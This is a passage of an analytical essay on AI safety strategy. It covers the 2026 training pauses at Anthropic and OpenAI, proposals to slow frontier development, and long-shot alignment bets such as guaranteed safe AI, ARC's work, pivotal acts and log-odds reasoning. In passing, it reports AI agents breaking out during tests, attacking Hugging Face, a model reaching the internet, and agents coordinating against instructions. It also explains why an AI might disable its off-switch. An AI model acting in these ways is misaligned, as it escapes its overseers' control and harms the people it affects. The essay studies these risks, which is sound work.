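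In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model, from February to June, and had probably given up a large part of its lead of several months. That is the longest delay of the year for a finished model, but it mostly affected who could use the model and may have slowed research inside Anthropic by much less than four months.

### Anthropic's six weeks

At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, along with cyber tests by outside organisations. The three break-ins by Claude, which it had disclosed a month earlier, were probably part of the reason.

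Amodei announced another delay on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had caused the delay.

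Anthropic used the pause to move staff from capability work to safety, security and monitoring. Dozens of engineers had already moved and more than 100 others were on their way, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

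In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) reports an estimate that dangerous systems will arrive only two or three days later as a result. This is the median from a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The estimated delay is short mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continued, so researchers could still improve existing models and develop methods that would make the next pretraining run better.

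A delay of two or three days is slightly longer than the 1.8 days that, in the running example, are worth as much as one researcher's five years of work. With 1,000 researchers, it gives the field about 5 to 8 extra researcher-years. If 150 engineers move to safety and stay for a year, they contribute up to 150 researcher-years, so their move may be worth around twenty times as much as the delay that attracted the headlines. This comparison overstates the engineers' contribution, since many of them will work on ordinary computer security and most are new to the subject.

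Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research that makes later models more capable. This is a better point for a delay, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and the wait interrupts that cycle in every generation. Lifland's group estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

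The table sets out the year's main pauses.

| When (2026) | What stopped | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack and test results for Astra |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Several weeks | The same |
| Summer | Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks | Probably break-ins during tests |
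| 20 September–1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| From late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October release cancelled | Internal alignment tests |
| November–January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard that Anthropic set itself |

### Research or incidents?

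Incidents caused most of the pauses in training. Research alone stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and research results combined with a written standard delayed parts of Astra's development. A standard also caused Anthropic's six-week delay, but Amodei had written in an essay two months earlier that the Hugging Face attack was one of two things that convinced him the industry must slow down. Without the attack, Anthropic might not have raised its standard in November.

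This fits the thermostat argument, in which visible failures make companies put more effort into safety. It also supports the expectation that warning signs would achieve more than papers. But the distinction between warning signs and research is less sharp than it looks, because the attack happened during a test of dangerous abilities. The same test would have been less alarming with better barriers.

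Research also affected what happened after each incident. METR's investigation of a puzzling break-in produced evidence that hundreds of agents could coordinate against instructions. OpenAI could restart training partly because detectors that read a model's internal activity already existed. If they hadn't, OpenAI might have paused for longer or restarted without them. Judging by the record of 2026, research rarely starts a pause in training by itself, but it strongly influences how people understand an incident and what they do during the pause.

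### Whether the frontier slowed down

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. So the best models were improving at least as fast as before, even though OpenAI had just paused some of its training.

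A two-week pause would hardly be visible in the index. The index rises by 16 points a year, so two weeks are worth about 0.6 points, and Epoch's score for one older model differed by 0.4 between two editions. The autumn pauses also came too late to affect the September score. A six-week standstill across the whole industry might be visible, since it would leave the index nearly 2 points lower than it would otherwise be, but no such standstill happened.

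Companies also stopped at different times. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models. It released two more models on 9 November, the month when its next pretraining run should have begun. When one leading company pauses and another keeps working, the pause delays the most capable models by less than its full length.

Meanwhile, the underlying pace of development may have increased. According to UNN, a METR study from November found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. A company that stopped completely for six weeks and then worked at double speed would be back on its old schedule after only six more weeks. The pauses of 2026 were probably far too short to offset this speedup.

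### Promises that companies can change

Events that year also suggested that standards are weaker than they look. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases the safeguards the company must have on what its models can do. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new policy does not require the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

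A comment on StanislavKrym's post shows why a company worried about AI might still refuse to stop alone. The company might think there is an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. By its own estimate, stopping would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 points. The argument's weakness is that every company can make it, since most presumably trust themselves more than their rivals. They could then all race, each believing that the others are the problem.

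Nine months after weakening its pledge, Anthropic postponed pretraining although no pledge required it to. That counts in the company's favour, but it also means nothing would have stopped it from carrying on. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company had mentioned the delay in a document for investors before its shares went on sale in November. The article accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement in that document would carry legal risk.

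A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and be using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. If so, the pause would have caused almost no delay. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic faked a pause it had announced so publicly, its own employees might expose it.

Government has not yet filled the gap. In September, six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence with President Trump. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force, so a company could ignore an auditor's advice if it found the advice too expensive.

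### Calls for a longer slowdown

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", some employees of AI companies asked only that the industry prepare for a possible slowdown, without setting a date or calling for an immediate pause. According to thezvi, people then debated when slowing down would be wise and whether it made sense to prepare. Preparation matters because an agreement to slow down is hard to design during a crisis.

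Amodei, who heads a company that would have to slow down, went further in his September essay and took up the argument for late time. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used it to improve alignment. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He argued that current models are capable enough that researchers can learn a great deal from them.

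He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Then democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. That step also helps verify a slowdown, because a competitor is more likely to believe in one that METR can watch from inside.

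In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned this into an outline for a US law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the pace of development and require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Lifland's group estimates that such a period would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

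The outline depends heavily on how good the tests are. Reviewing the essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports tests and audits but doubts they would force a company to do anything, because a reluctant company could write a risk report that satisfies the rules and reveals little. According to thezvi, companies have also given evaluators less access than a full employee would have, to protect their trade secrets.

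Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power companies spend on AI research. Amodei favours blocking models that reach a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety. If the tests worked perfectly, Amodei's approach would stop only the dangerous models. But regulators would have to judge how dangerous each model is, and Lifland thinks the science is not good enough to settle disputes about this. A limit on computing power is cruder, but computing power is easier to measure.

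OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the day Amodei's second essay appeared. UA.News reports that they suggested flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Such limits would also require a reliable way to measure ability, including in a model that had a reason to hide it.

### Plan A, Plan S and a delay of ten years

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026, describes a much longer delay, in which an agreement between the United States and China postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Lifland supports a deal of this kind because he doubts that anyone is only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. Researchers would use the extra years to find a method that people could trust with high confidence, and nobody would build systems capable of ending humanity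 until they had one. The United States could not delay that long alone without falling behind China, because its lead is far shorter than ten years.

Neither government would rely on the other's word. Verification would probably start with the specialised chips that large AI models need, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could track chips after they leave the factory and visit the places that hold them.

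It is harder to check what the chips are doing. One proposal is that developers keep detailed records of all their computations and inspectors repeat a random sample on machines they trust. Suppose a developer falsifies 1% of its records and inspectors repeat 300 of them. The chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This works only for chips the inspectors know about, so it would miss a secret data centre. The inspectors also have to repeat the computations without learning a company's trade secrets or helping a foreign government steal its models. Other proposals would limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can still run models for users but can't easily train a large one together. No rival powers have tried such a system, so research on it now could make a later agreement possible.

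Verification gets harder over time because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a given model. Suppose that requirement fell by two-thirds every year. After ten years, a training run would need about one 59,000th of the computing power it needs today, and a small hidden group of chips might be enough. Progress would probably be slower under an agreement, since researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, but negotiators would still have to keep lowering the limits or restrict the research.

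Plan S, the stricter alternative, does restrict research. It is a 2025 draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, track chips and check how people use them. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe. Plan S acknowledges that there is not yet enough political support for it.

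Lifland would prefer that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would fall back on Plan B. It would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks the benefits are too large to forgo, and he believes developers can make AI safe. The concern about authoritarian states applies mainly if the United States stops alone, which Plan A is meant to avoid. As thezvi notes, Amodei has not made clear whether he would oppose a pause by everyone. Whether China would agree is unknown. The two governments have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but that is a very small part of what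 Plan A would need.

His other objections are harder for supporters of Plan A to answer. A ten-year delay would come too late for many people whom an aligned superintelligence might have saved. In the running example, ten more years of work by 1,000 researchers would double total effort but lower takeover risk only from 30% to 25%. If AI made the researchers 5 to 10 times as productive throughout, the risk would fall to about 17–19%. It would come close to zero only if each doubling of effort reduced it by much more than the example assumes, or if the decade produced a breakthrough that a smooth curve leaves out.

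## Long shots: bets on a different way to succeed

Some researchers hope for a breakthrough rather than gradual progress. Such a long shot is unlikely to work, but it could remove much of the risk even if the standard approach of training, testing and monitoring fails.

A long shot's value depends on its chance of working when ordinary safety work fails, which happens 30% of the time in the running example. An idea that prevents a takeover in 2% of those cases lowers the total risk by 0.6 percentage points, about as much as 170 researchers each working for five years. Nobody knows how likely any real long shot is to work in those cases, and people disagree about whether very small probabilities should guide action at all.

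### Two meanings of "Hail Mary"

Most people in AI safety use "Hail Mary" to mean a desperate bet. The football term became popular in 1975, when Roger Staubach of the Dallas Cowboys won a play-off game with a long pass and said he had recited the Catholic prayer as he threw. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, used the term more modestly, for a fallback in case nobody worked out in time how to give a superintelligence the right values. He hoped the fallback would lead to an acceptable outcome, not the best one.

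Ideally, the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, but nobody could program that. A programmer could easily write the goal of calculating digits of pi, but a superintelligence with that goal would have no reason to spare anyone. Bostrom looked for a goal that was simple to program and might still lead an AI to treat people well. His proposal has five steps:

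1. The universe may be so large that other civilisations have built superintelligences, and some of these may care about beings like us.
2. Programmers make our AI want each distant superintelligence to produce a small object, such as a particular data file. Bostrom calls this object a cookie.
3. Our AI can't produce the distant cookies itself, but a distant superintelligence can make one at almost no cost.
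4. The two can never communicate, but each can predict how the other would respond to its choices. The distant AI makes a cookie because it predicts that ours will do something for it in return. Philosophers call this acausal trade.
5. Some distant AIs want people on Earth to do well, so our AI pays them partly by looking after us.

Programmers could combine this goal with whatever main goal they had managed to write. Leaving out a tiny extra term, Bostrom's formula is

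U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

where U₁ is the score on the main goal, U₂ is the share of distant superintelligences that make a cookie, and γ is the weight of the extra goal. Suppose the main goal goes wrong, and the AI wants only paperclips and controls 100 billion galaxies. If γ is 0.1, raising U₂ by one percentage point is worth about 0.1% of its paperclips, so it would give up as many as 100 million galaxies for that. Suppose the distant AIs capture 1% of this, 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have 1% of the influence within them. People would still get 100 galaxies. (Bostrom gives a billion galaxies and a thousand, but those figures fit a weight of 1.) Even very slight concern for people could be enough, because they need so little of what a superintelligence might control.

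Bostrom pointed out several ways this could fail. If influence depends on the share of superintelligences that make a cookie, each has a reason to copy itself, and together they might waste as many resources as they stand to gain. The programmers could count only superintelligences that arose independently, but then each would have a reason to stop others from arising. Our AI might also refuse to give anything in return if it expected distant AIs to make the same cookies for somebody else.

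Another, more basic problem is that Bostrom imagined programmers writing a goal into an AI, whereas developers now train neural networks and can't reliably give them even a simple goal. The fallback therefore requires solving part of the problem it was meant to avoid. It also depends on guesses about distant minds. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom developed a related idea, that a superintelligence should respect norms that powerful beings elsewhere may share. *What can we say about the cosmic host* raises the worry that such claims may be mostly unfalsifiable, and the same worry applies to the 2014 proposal.

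### AI that comes with a proof

Tests can miss a model's faults, so in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want developers to prove a limit on the harm an AI system can do. They compare this with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better understanding of the theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

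The guaranteed safe AI approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including any uncertainty about them. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a numerical limit that others can check.

Suppose an AI plans how to run an electricity grid. The world model covers the range of possible demand and the behaviour of the power lines, and the specification limits the chance of a blackout to one in a million per day. A program called a gatekeeper carries out a plan only if the verifier has proved that the plan stays within the limit. If no plan passes, a simpler controller takes over. This approach is an alternative to ordinary alignment because the operators don't need to know whether the AI has good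 intentions. A plan that secretly sabotaged the grid would fail the check.

The proof is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If someone proves that a system is safe over n steps, it will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, this is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A system that runs for a long time therefore needs an extremely good model, or regular checks that let people renew the guarantee for short periods.

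In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can prove much about the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program would run as designed, not that the rover would land safely. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

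He also argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would mean simulating a whole human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter replied that the supporters had asked for a narrower guarantee, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the researchers behind the original proposal, defends the proposal by pointing out that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof based on it then holds for any temperature below that limit. If sensors detect that reality has departed from the model, the system can switch to a backup controller.

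This works better for temperatures than for people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could model human psychology this way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow each person a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier could check safety for all of them. But if a reader might do almost anything with a chatbot's answer, hardly any answer would pass. They also reply that an AI able to take over would have to predict the world well, so a good enough model must be possible. That doesn't mean people could understand the model well enough to trust it, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in modelling human behaviour.

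Another objection is commercial. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomed using AI to write verified software but thought doing this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. If he is right, guaranteed safe AI would lower takeover risk only if governments required it or the most dangerous uses were also the easiest to verify.

### The British programme changes course

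The largest practical test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. When the programme began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

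ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation that would develop AI systems for this purpose, but it stopped the selection in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. When he mentioned this to a colleague, the colleague suggested stopping the selection immediately.

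ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems as well. The programme had rested partly on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA decided that events had disproved this. Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She has moved the £18 million into tools that help AI agents write proofs and help people check them. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in 2027.

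The new aim is more modest but easier to reach. In an earlier American programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Writing the proofs took a lot of work, but AI could now greatly reduce it. Better protected software would have helped against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But a secure firewall is one more layer of defence and doesn't place every powerful AI under proven safeguards, so most of the programme's value now comes from marginal risk reduction. The larger idea has lost its best-funded test, although nobody has shown that the mathematics can't work.

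### Explaining networks and understanding agents

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) after leaving OpenAI. Its researchers want to use a neural network's structure to predict what it will do, without running it on every kind of input.

Let M(x) be a model's answer to an input x. Let C be a program that gives 1 if the answer would be catastrophic and 0 if it wouldn't. ARC wants to estimate the average of C(M(x)) over the inputs the model might receive. The obvious method, trying many inputs and counting the failures, can miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in 100 million inputs, a million trials have a 99% chance of finding no failures.

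Suppose researchers learn from an explanation of the network that this failure requires two internal signals at once, and each appears on one input in 10,000. A million trials would show each signal about 100 times. If the signals are independent, they can multiply the two probabilities and get 1 in 100 million without seeing a failure. If the explanation shows that one signal makes the other more likely, they can raise the estimate.

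Most interpretability researchers look for explanations that people can read. According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC's explanations may be as large and as hard to understand as the model itself, because only an algorithm has to use them. People therefore don't have to keep up as models grow. But the approach works only if such explanations exist for the largest models and a computer can find them with a reasonable amount of compute. Someone also has to define a catastrophe precisely enough for a program to detect it, or find a method that doesn't need a definition.

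ARC has made progress on a very small scale, moving closer to matching the accuracy of sampling in some settings, including networks with random weights and trained networks with two layers. One researcher says on ARC's website that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since 2022. Christiano, who had been working mostly with governments, has returned as executive director and calls the research "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. He planned to focus mainly on it for six months.

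ARC's work is a long shot mainly because these results may not carry over to models many millions of times as large. A more basic doubt, raised by a commenter on Christiano's announcement, is that if alignment is a relation between a model and something outside it, the model's computations may not contain the necessary information. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* maps how the problems depend on each other. Some goals require ARC to solve every subproblem, while for others solving any one is enough, so the chance of success is hard to estimate even for someone who knows how each part is going.

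Theories of agency start further from today's systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years on what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and pursue goals. One problem it studied was how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. An AI that expects to score 10 points if it finishes its task and 0 if someone stops it has a reason to disable the switch. Designers could give it 10 points in both cases, but then it has no reason to preserve the switch when it builds a new version of itself. If they set the reward for being stopped even slightly above 10, it will press the switch itself.

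With a good theory, designers would know what kind of system to build and which apparent solutions would fail. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, still offers work on agent foundations because experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems. The strongest objection is that nobody writes a scoring rule like this into a modern language model, so a theory could be correct about ideal agents and still be useless to the engineers who train these models.

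### Making people smarter first

If alignment is too hard for today's researchers, perhaps smarter people could solve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, call for stopping the development of superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and suggest research on raising human intelligence. This bet requires a method that produces very large gains, enough people willing to use it, and enough time for them to do research before anyone builds superintelligence.

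Companies already offer a weak version. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation can choose among embryos by a genetic score that partly predicts intelligence. The average gain is roughly

gain = i × r × s

where i is how far the best of a batch stands above the average, measured in standard deviations, r is the correlation between the score and IQ among siblings, and s is the spread of IQ among siblings. With ten embryos, i is about 1.5. If r is 0.25 and s is 11 points, the gain is about 4 IQ points. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that one American company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising more than six.

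A gain of a few IQ points won't produce people who can solve problems that defeat the best researchers alive, so supporters hope for much stronger methods, such as editing many genes at once. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, compared the options in 2024 and thought that changing or selecting the genes of future children was the most promising way to get large gains. In 2025 the company Preventive raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing, but its stated aim is to prevent inherited disease. Many countries ban the implantation of edited embryos, and an editing mistake could harm a child for life.

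The biggest difficulty is time. A child conceived in 2027 would be about 12 in 2040, when the ten-year delay in Plan A ends. Methods that work on adults would be faster, but nobody has yet used brain implants or gene editing to raise the general intelligence of healthy adults by a large amount.

Smarter people could also bring the danger sooner. If they chose their work as researchers do now, perhaps 30 would work on making AI more capable for every one who worked on safety. Supporters can answer that people with better judgment might take the risk more seriously. They can also answer that an agreement could prohibit the dangerous work in the meantime, but then this bet depends on a long delay.

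### One act to end the danger

A pivotal act is a single action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that one would be necessary. He expected several other groups to be able to build an AI that could destroy the world about two years after the first group could. If the first group built only a weak and safe system, in his view, a less careful group would still cause the catastrophe. So the first group would have to use its AI to stop the others.

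His usual example was an AI that builds tiny machines to destroy the world's graphics chips. He said he was not recommending this and had chosen it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He also argued that nobody had found an action both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work.

A pivotal act needs an AI that does one enormous task reliably, which may be easier than making an AI share all human values. But the group attempting it also has to be ahead of everyone else, keep control of its AI, and avoid being stopped. The effect has to last, even though people could rebuild any chips they lost. The rest of the world would also have to trust the group not to use the same power to rule.

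Critch, who reviewed directions for safety research with Krueger, had criticised such plans two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He thought merely intending a pivotal act would do harm. If a company plans to shut down all its competitors by force, those competitors have a reason to race it, and governments have a reason to treat it as a threat. The company's own staff may also stop trusting each other. Critch preferred that a group with a strong AI use it to demonstrate the danger, so that governments and other institutions with legitimate authority could enforce limits together.

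A small reaction from rivals could cancel the benefit. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of carrying out a successful pivotal act, which would remove the whole 30% takeover risk. The plan lowers the total risk by 3 percentage points. But if fear of the plan makes rivals race, adding 3.4 points to the risk in the other 90% of cases, the plan makes a catastrophe slightly more likely overall. Keeping the plan secret might prevent this reaction, but rivals could still suspect that it exists.

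No leading company has announced such a plan. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that governments would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI, which supports Critch's warning. OpenAI didn't control the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a company that attempted a pivotal act with similar agents might cause the disaster it hoped to prevent.

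The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Critch depends largely on whether governments can act in time. If they can, the open process Critch proposes could achieve the same end as a pivotal act with much less danger of war. If they can't, that process fails, but its failure wouldn't make a pivotal act more likely to work. Yudkowsky now argues for an international halt.

### Why MIRI turned from research to a halt

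MIRI began in 2000 and for many years was the best-known organisation doing theoretical alignment research. In 2017 it started a new line of work to complement agent foundations. Three years later it announced that this effort had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus.

In January 2024 MIRI made policy its first priority, public communication its second and research its third. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. The agent foundations researchers left MIRI later that year, and a new technical team began working on how to verify an international agreement. Plan S came out of this new direction.

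MIRI's leaders decided that theory was too slow, not that it was useless. Suppose a theory needs another 10 to 30 years of work, with every length in that range equally likely. If dangerous systems are five years away, the theory has no chance of arriving in time, and a five-year delay doesn't change that. A ten-year delay gives it a 25% chance, and a twenty-year delay 75%. Ordinary safety work benefits from the first extra month, but a slow bet may gain nothing until a delay has lasted for years. The same is true of human intelligence enhancement, and this explains why people who favour such bets often ask for a halt much longer than Amodei's year or two.

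AI could shorten the wait by doing some of the theoretical work. But in the 2026 trials of agents on open research questions, the agents were good at engineering and bad at judging ideas, which is most of what theory depends on. A halt on more capable AI would also limit how much AI could help with theory.

Buying time also depends on alignment research, because if nobody does that work during a long halt, people will face the same danger when it ends. So a funder who expects a halt has more reason to pay for slow research, while a funder who expects dangerous systems within five years should mostly look for long shots that could be ready by then.

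### How a funder could recognise progress

Most long shots fail, so a funder can't judge one by whether it has succeeded yet. She can ask for an intermediate result that is likely if the idea is sound and unlikely if it isn't.

Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being sound and would cost £20 million to develop. The first stage costs £2 million and ends with a test that a sound idea passes 60% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. Passing raises the chance that the idea is sound to 40%, and failing lowers it to about 5%. If sound ideas passed 90% of the time and unsound ones 80%, the test would be nearly useless, because passing would raise the chance only to 11%.

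If the funder pays for both stages regardless of the test result, she spends £200 million for every sound idea she develops. If she stops after a failed test, the average cost of each attempt falls to £4.7 million and the cost per sound idea to about £78 million. But she then abandons 40% of the sound ideas, so she might allow a second attempt if the researchers can explain exactly why the first one failed.

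ARC's work suits this kind of test. Its researchers can compare their estimates with those from sampling, using the same amount of computation, and then move to larger networks. A funder could agree with them in advance on the network size they should reach by a certain date. If the method stopped working at three layers, that would show where the theory fails and could help others choose a different approach. MIRI's research from 2017 was harder to judge from outside because MIRI kept most of the results private.

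Work on human enhancement can also produce early evidence, even though children born from selected embryos would take decades to grow up. Researchers can use existing data to check whether a genetic score predicts differences between siblings. If it doesn't, a funder can end its support before anyone uses the score to choose an embryo.

ARIA funded the work in stages and stopped before giving out its largest grant, because AI had advanced faster than it expected and agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely. Other funders learned from this that a long shot can lose its purpose while its science is still going well, but they learned little about whether a verifier could guarantee the behaviour of a powerful AI. To learn more about this, a funder would have to set a task, such as controlling part of a real electricity grid, and invite outsiders to look for harmful plans that the verifier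 accepts.

No comparable test exists for acausal trade with distant superintelligences, because nobody can observe whether they respond. A pivotal act is almost as hard to test, since practising one could start the conflict Critch warned about and a failed attempt might leave no chance to try again. A funder could still pay for small theoretical studies of either, but she would never see the evidence that would justify a larger grant.

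## Acting when the odds look low

In the running example, humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding a takeover, but some people in the field think the real chance is 1% or less. If they are right, humanity is near the flat bottom of the S-shaped success curve, where a project that doubles a 0.1% chance of survival still leaves a takeover almost certain. Someone who believes this may give up, or pick a wild scheme because nothing else seems enough.

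On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed a way of coping that he called "death with dignity". He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and that nobody else was on course to. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* explains his idea as a change of goal. Instead of aiming for humanity's survival, a goal that a pessimist expects to miss, people should aim to raise its log-odds, which they can do even if everybody dies in the end. They could also try to change their psychology, which is hard, or talk themselves into believing survival is likely.

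Some readers took Yudkowsky's essay for a joke because of its date. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, replied that he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other occasions. But not everyone at MIRI was as pessimistic. In a survey a year earlier, five of its researchers gave estimates of the risk that ranged from 66% to 98%.

### Measuring work in log-odds

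The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds are the logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 1% chance has log-odds of about −4.6. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.105. Yudkowsky measured log-odds in bits, and adding one bit doubles the odds.

| Chance of survival before | After adding 0.1 to the log-odds | After adding one bit |
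|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| 70% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

The same improvement of 0.1 adds about 0.1 percentage points to a 1% chance and 2.5 points to a 50% chance.

Log-odds make it easier for optimists and pessimists to discuss a project, and one alignment researcher liked the measure for this reason despite disagreeing with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims. Suppose a breakthrough lowers an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. The optimist thinks the risk has halved and the pessimist thinks it has barely changed, but both think the odds of survival have slightly more than doubled. Another reader compared the optimist and pessimist to two plane crash survivors swimming to shore, who can agree on how far they have swum even if they disagree about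 how far away the shore is.

Maximising average log-odds of survival as an ultimate goal can lead to strange choices. Suppose one policy gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and another gives either 0.1% or 1%, depending on a coin toss. The second policy is better, because its overall chance is 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32%, so someone who maximised average log-odds would reject it. When a commenter raised this problem, Yudkowsky answered that log-odds are a guide for the short run, and that only the probability of survival matters in the long run. Similarly, a gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't stake all his money on a 51% chance of doubling it.

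Log-odds also leave out how much good a project does. The log-odds gain that gives one researcher a 1 in 28,000 chance of preventing a takeover in the running example would give only about a 1 in 590,000 chance if the chance of survival were 1%. A pessimist can ignore this when choosing between two alignment projects, but not when comparing alignment with other good causes or deciding how much of her life to give up for it. Yudkowsky applied this to himself. He worked hardest, to the point of burning out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and he later allowed himself to work less hard.

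### Helping in the world as it probably is

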